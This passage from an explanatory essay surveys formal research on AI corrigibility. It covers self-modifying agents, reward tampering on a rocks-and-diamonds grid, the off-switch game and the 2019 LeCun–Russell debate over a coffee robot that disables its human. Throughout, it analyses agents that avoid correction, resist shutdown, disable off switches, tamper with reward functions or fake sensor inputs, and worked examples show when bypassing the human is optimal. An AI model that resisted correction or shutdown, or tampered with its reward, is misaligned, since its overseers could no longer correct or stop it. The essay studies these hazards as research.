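Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, a policy of always selecting the constant function is optimal because it achieves the highest possible value. This would hold even if the agent foresaw its own random play, because it would score that play with the new function. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a change to the agent itself have the same value. The agent might therefore wreck its own program without expecting to lose anything.

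The theorem about realistic agents shows that they keep acting optimally by their original utility function, whatever changes they make to themselves. To prove this, suppose the agent considers a successor that would make a worse move after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this successor has lower expected utility than one without that mistake, and the agent won't select it. The successor it does select chooses its own successor in the same way, and so on. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster, and its designers don't need to penalise self-modification to keep it safe.

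Hibbard had already proved that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. But an ignorant agent also has such a policy, and may still harm itself by following a different optimal one. Everitt and colleagues' result is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The guarantee applies only to situations the agent reaches, so the agent may select a successor that would act terribly in situations that can't arise.

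So the realistic agent protects its goal, as Omohundro predicted, and the hedonistic agent types the command. The two arguments don't contradict each other because they are about agents that evaluate the future differently. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal preservation works only if the agent can anticipate the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Omohundro stated the first requirement in his talk, but the second was easier to overlook because it appeared only in phrases like "from its current perspective".

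Everitt and colleagues define good performance as a high expected score on the original utility function, taking the effects of self-modification into account. A realistic agent maximises exactly that quantity, so they call its good performance "nearly tautological". Writing down the alternatives was more useful than this result, because it showed that a designer who asks only for an agent that maximises utility hasn't yet chosen between three very different designs.

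### When a stable goal is a problem

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the function is wrong, so it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in it. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts such corrections, and Everitt and colleagues list the lack of corrigibility among the problems with realistic agents. In value learning, the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent finds out what people want, but a realistic agent will prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore at random, since random exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

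The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. Like the delusion box, this would corrupt the utility function's input while leaving the function itself intact.

The guarantee also depends on perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for an agent that sometimes chooses a suboptimal action, has values that don't quite match human ones, has an inaccurate model of its environment, or discounts the future at the wrong rate. The option to self-modify can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that starts out aligned can gradually become misaligned. The step-by-step proof for realistic agents suggests why, since it requires each version of the agent to choose its successor perfectly. If one version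 chooses slightly badly, a worse agent makes the next choice.

### Giving the reward function a place in the world

Everitt and Hutter later wrote *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (last revised in 2021) with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. It describes designs that would remove an agent's reason to interfere with its reward. The paper defines the "reward process" as the program that computes the reward, the sensors that supply its data, and any channel through which a user can update it. Reward tampering means improperly influencing this process. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with the information that goes into it. An agent that merely finds a situation that a badly designed reward function scores too highly is hacking its reward without tampering.

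An ordinary MDP can't represent tampering with the reward function, because it assumes that the function never changes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) drops this assumption by giving the reward function its own variable at every time step. The justification is that some physical system has to compute the reward, and an agent may be able to modify that system. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna use the same device. They write *S*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t*, Θₜ for the reward function in place at that time, and Θ\* for the intended reward function. The observed reward is then *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), and the intended reward is *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ\*). An action *A*₁ can influence the next reward by two routes:

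$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

The user cares about the state of the world and rarely about the reward function for its own sake. The designers therefore want the agent to earn its reward through *S*₂, but it could also earn reward by tampering with the reward function, through Θ₂.

Not every influence on the reward function is improper, since the user may want to update it. The paper deals with this by listing the conditions the user relies on, such as that the agent won't edit the source code. The agent tampers if it makes one of them fail. An MDP doesn't identify any part of the world as the reward function, so the modeller has to add that information. Without it, two people could agree on every state, probability and reward in an MDP and still disagree about whether the agent had tampered.

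### Rocks and diamonds

The running example in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two squares elsewhere on the grid hold the reward parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and the reward at each step is

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in goal})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in goal})$$

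The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. When the agent steps on the user's square, the user sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1. When it steps on a parameter's square, that parameter changes sign. The user is relying on the agent not to walk around the user's square or step on the parameters' squares.

**The standard agent** maximises the rewards it will actually receive, as calculated by whichever reward function is in place at the time. The hedonistic agent evaluates the future in the same way. The standard agent's best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and then collect everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it gets 2 points per step, while the original and corrected functions would both give it 0.

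Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code once they have proved that the rewrite will help. The agent simulates the states that a plan would lead to, and it scores all of them with the reward function it has now. The four researchers call this current-reward-function optimisation. At time *k*, the agent stops maximising the sum on the left and maximises the one on the right:

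$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Editing the reward function no longer makes a given future look better to the agent, but it can still change which future comes about, because later versions of the agent will act on whatever function they have. An agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then, after a correction, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Planning theorists call such behaviour time-inconsistent. A designer has to decide whether the agent should take its own future reversals into account when planning. The 2021 paper calls agents that do so "TI-considering" and agents that don't "TI-ignoring". They evaluate plans in the same way as the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016, respectively.

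The realistic agent foresees that if it visits the user, it will start collecting diamonds, which is a loss under its current reward function. So it avoids the user, leaves the parameters alone and collects rocks. This is the goal preservation that Omohundro described. Keeping the reward function unchanged amounts to tampering here because the user was relying on the agent not to avoid the correction.

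**The ignorant agent** plans as if it will always value rocks, so it has no reason to avoid the user. On this grid, the user stands directly below the agent's starting square and a wall is to the agent's right, so the short route to the rocks crosses the user's square. The agent takes that route, the user corrects its reward function, and the agent collects diamonds from then on. "Ignorant" describes only how the agent plans. It could have a perfect model of how users update reward functions and still choose its actions as if no update were coming.

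In 2016 the ignorant agent was a cautionary example, because it might damage itself by accident. On the grid, it does what the user wants while the realistic agent doesn't. In both cases, the ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function, good or bad. It would have had no reason to avoid the parameter squares if they had been on the shortest route. The four researchers present the choice as a trade-off that depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

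### Agents that look forward to being corrected

An ignorant agent accepts corrections but can't prepare for them. As an alternative, the four researchers consider "uninfluenceable learning", in which the agent learns what the user wants through a process whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 value learner had a similar property as long as it took only permitted actions.

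**The direct learner** tries to maximise the intended reward, *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ\*), but doesn't know Θ\*. It treats what the user tells it as evidence about Θ\*. No square on the grid contains Θ\*, so the agent can't tamper with it. If the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and collects them. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of information, the agent would not revise its estimate based on what that source said.

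**The counterfactual agent** maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Suppose that policy is to walk to the user and stay there, and the agent has already learned how the user responds to visits. The agent can work out that the policy would have left it with a function that rewards diamonds, so it maximises that function.

| Design | Reward function it plans with | User and parameter squares | Collects |
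|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever is in place at each future step | Sets both parameters to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Realistic | The present one | Avoids both | Rocks |
| Ignorant | The present one | Neither avoids the user nor changes the parameters | Diamonds |
| Direct learner | The intended one, as far as it can tell | Goes to the user at once | Diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one a harmless policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction | Diamonds |

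The learners have an advantage when the agent doesn't yet know its future task. They can plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. But the direct learner needs a rule for how the user's behaviour depends on the user's wishes. The designers have to supply this rule, because the agent never observes Θ\* and so can't learn the rule from experience. They often assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but data that the agent has corrupted won't fit that assumption. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent doesn't need such a rule, but it may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

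The four researchers suggest combining the designs. An agent could learn the user's wishes in one of these ways but, like the ignorant agent, remain indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch to a process that always returns the current reward function.

### Three assumptions and what fails without them

The results for the realistic and ignorant agents depend on assumptions about how the reward function is connected to everything else. In a causal influence diagram, the modeller makes each of these assumptions by leaving out an arrow.

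The reward function has to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Otherwise the agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Omohundro's talk includes a more hostile version, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent could make itself want revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal this to its rivals to deter them. In Omohundro's 2013 article, a defeated military system accepts changes that preserve some of its goals to avoid being destroyed, and a criminal system adds respect for the law to its utility function to stay out of prison. In all these cases, the agent gains because others react to the function itself.

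The function also has to be *state-based*, meaning that the reward at each moment depends on the state of the world at that moment and not on which reward function the agent has then. Omohundro describes an agent that breaks this rule. Its utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero, so its best action is to overwrite that function. He doubted that anyone would want to build such a system.

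For the realistic agent, the reward function must also be *uninformative*, meaning it contains no clues about how the world will develop. If it contains such clues, the agent may want to edit the function to see how the user responds, since the response could reveal something useful. The ignorant agent doesn't need this assumption if it plans as if its later selves won't observe the new function.

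Omohundro mentioned one other exception, the case of an agent that deletes rarely used parts of its utility function to free up storage. This is arguably another failure of privacy, since the stored function takes up resources the agent could use for something else.

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues combined these assumptions into a single condition called "modification independence", which they described as mainly technical. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* separates it into three parts and gives examples of what goes wrong when the reward function isn't private or is informative. The four researchers say the assumptions would have been easy to miss without careful causal modelling, and concede that in many contexts they may not fully hold.

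Omohundro found several of these exceptions without a formal diagram, but he presented them as odd cases with no common explanation. The diagram explains them as connections between the reward function and the rest of the world, and it adds a case he didn't list, the informative function. It also makes the exceptions look less odd, since a company that deploys an AI system will probably let other people find out what the system is trying to do, and the reward function will then no longer be private.

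### Why a diagram can only rule an incentive out

As with the system that recommends posts, a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because a path shows only that one variable can affect another. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the path through Θ₂ is still there, but the agent gains nothing by using it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* claims that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward function, meaning that tampering could be a way for it to get more reward. It claims that an ignorant agent "lacks" an instrumental goal of influencing its reward function if that function is private and state-based. The wording differs because the diagram alone justifies the claim about the ignorant agent, while showing that a standard agent really would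 tamper requires a concrete case with numbers, such as the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

Another rule for reading the diagrams applies to the direct learner. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. What the user tells the direct learner affects its reward only by guiding what it does next, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying the user's answers. It may gain by getting more of them, however, and the diagram represents polite questions and interrogation the same way. The four researchers warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

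### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave its reward function unchanged and feed it false information, as it does with a delusion box. The four researchers imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They show the same behavior in an adapted version of the grid, where the agent sees only four nearby squares and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. Its best plan is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal. If the agent also uses that camera to find its way around, covering the view makes navigation harder. If the reward function has a separate sensor, the agent can fool it without blinding itself, so the incentive is stronger.

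One remedy is to calculate the reward from the full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only for following that policy. On the grid, this function would reward the agent for taking a step up, moving right, and stopping. But designers who knew the right policy in such detail could usually program it directly.

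The other remedy is Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that remembers taping a diamond to its lens won't believe that the diamond is real. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to alter the model that produces them. The four researchers show that an agent has no such reason if it plans as if its model will stay the same, provided that the model is private and the reward function is fixed. They propose combining this design with the ignorant agent's indifference to changes in its reward function, to remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

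### What the results cover

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes online reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns while acting in the environment that produces its rewards. Developers often collect data first and train on it afterwards. The researchers expect many of their results to carry over to that setting in some form, but leave the details to later work. They also assume that the agent has clearly defined actions and observations and a single fixed task. Their designs don't supply a good reward function, so an ignorant agent with a bad one and no user to correct it would keep collecting rocks.

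The four researchers cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions it goes on to take, may naturally behave like the realistic agent. Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available next action even when it takes a different one, may naturally behave like the ignorant agent. If so, a developer who compares algorithms only on how fast they learn could unknowingly be choosing whether the agent resists correction. The researchers say an important next step is to run experiments with agents that can tamper.

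They say they focus "solely on outer alignment", which concerns whether the objective used in training is the right one. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model actually pursues that objective. Their claims apply to an agent that optimises the objective its designers wrote down. A neural network trained on the ignorant agent's objective might still learn to avoid the user for reasons that the diagram doesn't show.

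## Can a toy model show that a machine will resist being switched off?

Switching a machine off is the bluntest way to correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Omohundro's reasoning suggests this might be hard, because a machine can't pursue its goal while it is off. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, turned this into a slogan: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

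### The exchange of September 2019

In September 2019, several prominent AI researchers argued about the slogan in public, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote. The debate began when Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter objected by citing the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that survival and power are useful for almost any goal, so a machine might seek them without a drive to dominate.

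Russell offered a proof using a toy MDP in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the agent will necessarily press the button as part of the optimal solution, without any hatred or survival instinct. He added that nobody could address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

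LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

1. The robot stops needing to survive once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Only an unbelievably stupid designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. A competent designer would also keep a way to add new terms later, much as education and laws shape what people want.
4. Any machine is open to physical attack, and a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent.
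5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

He compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. That is true, but why would anyone leave out the brakes?

Zador questioned whether killing the human was optimal. He argued that people might retaliate, or build "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot, so an attack would make the robot less likely to deliver the coffee. An omnipotent robot wouldn't face that risk, but it could protect itself in many other ways, such as by putting a forcefield around its off switch. Zador concluded that killing humans would almost never be the best plan in a realistic scenario. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a coffee robot that could kill people without also making it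 rank a human life above a cup of coffee.

Russell's claim was about the MDP as he defined it. He replied to Zador that 2 + 2 doesn't stop being 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He told Rossi that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, because the standard approach to AI assumes a fixed, known objective.

### The coffee robot in numbers

In a version of Russell's MDP with illustrative numbers, the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. If it goes straight for the coffee, the human switches it off on the way with probability *p* = 0.01, so this plan is worth 0.99. If it disables the human first, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so that plan is worth 1. The optimal policy is to disable the human, and it would be the same if *p* were one in a million.

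Each objection changes a number in this model. LeCun's safeguard term is a penalty *c* that the robot pays for disabling the human. Zador's retaliation is a probability *q* that the attempt fails and the coffee never arrives, and LeCun's points about physical attack and a second machine also raise *q*. Disabling someone takes time too, so we can multiply the value of the delayed coffee by a discount factor γ. The robot then disables the human only if

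$$\gamma(1-q)-c \;>\; 1-p$$

| Illustrative case | Fetch directly | Disable the human first | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling is free, certain and instant; *p* = 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | Disable |
| Safeguard penalty, *c* = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Fetch |
| Risk of retaliation, *q* = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Fetch |
| Delay, γ = 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Fetch |
| All three, but *p* = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | Disable |

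Russell's "however small" is correct only if disabling the human has no drawback for the robot, meaning that *c* and *q* are 0 and γ is 1. Otherwise, the robot disables the human only if the chance of being switched off is above a threshold, which is about 12% with all three drawbacks from the table.

The model is still a counterexample to one of LeCun's arguments. According to a magazine article included in the transcript, he told the BBC that there would be no *Terminator* scenario, because nobody would build human drives such as self-preservation into robots. The coffee robot has no such drive in its objective, yet it disables the human in the first row. In the same article, Russell says that a machine with any goal has a reason to preserve itself, and that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". The MDP supports the first statement much better than the second, because avoiding shutdown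 is worth *p* to the robot in every row of the table, but something else outweighs it in three of the five rows.

### How far the safeguards reach

The parameters also show when each objection fails. Retaliation deters a robot that might lose. As a robot becomes more capable, *q* should fall, and Zador granted that an omnipotent robot would have nothing to fear. Most of the robot's incentive not to resist then has to come from the penalty *c*.

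A fixed penalty deters the robot only if the stakes are small. If we ignore retaliation and delay, a robot that will deliver *V* cups of coffee unless it is switched off will disable the human whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. When the chance of being switched off is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 deters a robot that will fetch one cup, but not one that will fetch a hundred, because disabling the human gains the first robot only 0.01 points and the second a full point. LeCun's first reason therefore matters, since a robot with one small errand has little to lose, while one with an open-ended objective may always have more to gain by staying on.

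*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) finds a similar dependence in a more elaborate model. A learner, called the child, can disable a supervisor, called the mother, whose requests interrupt the child's rewards. The model's formula implies that, in the paper's training environment, the child does better by switching the mother off if the reward for serving a request is less than about 0.82 times the child's own reward per step. To prevent this, the reward for serving requests would have to grow with whatever else the child could earn.

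The penalty also has to cover every way of avoiding shutdown, since the robot will choose whichever one reduces its reward least. If *c* applies only to harming the human, the robot can put up Zador's forcefield instead. Zador meant this example as an argument against Russell, and it weakens the claim that the robot would kill anyone. But Russell replied that he also wanted to prevent a robot that nobody can switch off.

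### What they disagreed about

None of the participants found a mistake in Russell's MDP. When Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was optimal, he was thinking of a world in which people fight back, while Russell was defending a model in which they can't. Zador later compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. That is a solution, he wrote, but not a natural or likely one. His claim is about how common such solutions are, which a single MDP can't settle. Later theorems about typical goals address it more directly.

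The participants also disagreed about what people will build. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks once it saw the side effects. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun thought it showed the normal process of finding a problem and fixing it. Both descriptions fit the facts, but neither settles whether a much more capable system would let its owners make the change. LeCun assumed it would, because people can physically modify a machine's firmware. But the realistic agent on the diamond grid avoids this kind of correction, so whether an update mechanism works depends partly on how the agent evaluates its own future.

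Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' values right, while Russell wasn't willing to accept the remaining risk. LeCun eventually listed points they might all agree on, including that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they might still disagree about the risk, which the coffee MDP doesn't estimate, of accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that can't be modified and enough power to threaten humanity.

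### A robot that doesn't know what the human wants

In the debate, Russell proposed that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. "The Off-Switch Game", a paper he had already co-written, models the alternative. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot is designed to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once without consulting the human, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

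Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to *U* = +10 and 0.4 to *U* = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows *U* will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. The robot gains by leaving its off switch alone, because the human will press it only when the action would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a classical theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

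The coffee robot gets no such benefit because its human presses the switch with the same probability whether or not the coffee is a good idea. For a known *U*, waiting is then worth only a fraction of *U*, and the robot does at least as well by choosing the better of acting and shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override leaves an agent worse off whatever its goal, but makes an exception for the same reason. Its argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled, and without that assumption override can become a benefit.

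### How reliable the human has to be

People make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, the robot loses some good actions and carries out some bad ones, so in the example above waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 40%, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The same rule holds for other beliefs:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Waiting is best if the human errs less than |
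|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is 99% sure that its action is right will bypass a human who is wrong one time in fifty. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the designers of a dangerously overconfident machine would be relying on the same calculation as the car's designers.

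Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π̇ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose choices depend on *U*, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just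 five statistics.

If the robot has no uncertainty, even a small chance of human error removes its reason to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this in its own version of the game, where deferring to an error-prone human is never optimal for a robot that is certain what the human prefers. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because then it won't know which actions to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

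*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how small the advantage of asking first can be, using Russell's example of an assistant called Rob who may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks that her utility from the booking could be anywhere from −40 to 60 with equal probability, booking has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has 18. If he thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking has 40 and asking has 40.5. Rob still prefers to ask, but he would book without asking if asking lowered the expected utility by more than 0.5. Mishearing Alice could also make asking the worse option. If Rob sometimes mistakes her yes for a no and her no for a yes, and always does what he thinks he heard, an error rate above about 1.2% makes asking worse than booking.

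Neth also questions whether a robot would value information at all. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would have to approximate it, and a sensible one would assign some probability to failing. Neth points out that for any nonzero chance of failure, there is some situation in which an expected-utility maximiser should refuse free information. That doesn't show that such situations are common, or that they would involve an off switch.

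### A robot that is uncertain about the wrong thing

The robot in the off-switch game has correct beliefs about what the human might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game, in which a robot infers a person's preferences from what the person does.)

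In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A working robot learns about θ from the human's instructions and chooses accordingly. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. By that formula the risky action is better whatever θ is, so learning about θ from the human would not change the robot's choice.

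If the human tells the faulty robot to shut down, it carries on. A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which loses the human 50 points, or 2.5 points on average. That is more than the human can gain on average from all the other cases combined, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result. The faulty robot's uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because the mistake is in a part of the model that the robot treats as certain.

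Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can now ask for the safe action and switch the robot off if it starts on the risky one. The human then gets 1 point with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The repair fails if the robot can avoid the states in which the command works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a working robot will then shut down too. Carey also tries a reward exactly equal to what the robot would have expected to get by continuing. The faulty robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if that would leave it slightly better off, for example because it can reuse the button's parts.

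These examples don't contradict the original theorem, which assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey objects that people want an off switch precisely for cases where such assumptions fail. He recommends looking for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of the code is wrong.

### Learn first, then stop deferring

Even an AI with no bugs might treat deference as temporary. The entry *updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is right and believes that humans know. It may do better to avoid shutdown, learn what it can by observing people, and then pursue the goal on its own, even though its uncertainty seems to be a reason to let them switch it off. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to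 protect itself now.

In the earlier example, suppose the robot can disable its switch, study the human, and then decide for itself whether to act, with an error rate of *d*. This plan is worth 6 − 10*d*, while waiting for the human's decision is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot prefers to disable the switch if it expects to judge the human's interests better than the human does. The argument needs this condition, because the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged something close to this problem, noting that a robot with another source of information about its objective might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.

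In this version, a robot that disables its switch still does what is best for the human. The entry deals more with an AI whose method of learning leads it to the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people because it is uncertain about the colour, and once they answer "red", it no longer needs them.

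Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky both sent comments on that post. Russell answered that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, so the robot should propose it and let the human decide, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He also thought the paperclip example proved very little, because an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He added that if the AI's goal ended up only slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9% of the utility they could have had. Yudkowsky, who defended the objection, replied that the AI doesn't have to be certain, as long as it expects that further observation won't resolve its remaining doubts. He also predicted that any learning rule people currently know how to state would lead to a goal far from human values.

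According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute seems to depend on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what humans want that can't be corrected. Yudkowsky's argument holds if it could, and Russell's holds if it couldn't. Carey's worked example of a sign error shows that such a model is possible. But Carey chose the 10% error rate to make a point, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky derived a probability. As in 2019, they mostly disagreed about what designers will manage to build.

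### A robot that knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the human and the AI different information. Both still want the same outcome, the human is rational, and asking carries no penalty, but the AI may do better by bypassing the off switch.

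In one example, an AI has code that would delete some files for a human. The human knows which version of the operating system is running but can't see the code. The AI can see whether the code is legacy or modern but doesn't know the operating system version. All four combinations are equally likely, and if nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
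|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for permission. A human with version 1.0 expects −1 on average from running the code and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. Now suppose the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Legacy code earns 1 on average. When the AI asks, the human can infer that the code is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0, where it earns 5. The average payoff rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

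Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. They also found cases where giving the human more information makes the AI defer less. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit, the AI always waits. If the human can see the full version number, the AI waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking. Adding one more message that the AI can send to the human can also turn an AI that always waits into one that almost never does, although an AI that can communicate everything it sees can always defer.

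Bypassing the human is good for the human in all these examples, because the AI has the right goal by assumption. But an observer who saw the AI disable its off switch couldn't tell whether it was being helpful or had Carey's sign error. The result also makes the original theorem less reassuring for very capable systems, which are likely to know things their users don't.

### Requests, penalties and their price

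Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, generalises the coffee argument to an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley proves that under some innocuous-looking conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to cause one. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not whether it manipulated the button, which in the coffee MDP amounts to setting *c* to 0. LeCun's safeguard term would violate this condition, so the theorem doesn't refute his proposal, although Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike manipulating the button.

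In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorem leaves out the moment when someone asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. A request is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. To show that the shutdown problem threatens human survival, one would have to show that an agent would resist an emphatic request to stop when its actions were leading to catastrophe, and Thorstad finds that the existing arguments don't establish this. Agents may not always do what we want, but Thorstad says the same of the dog, which is no threat to its owner's life.

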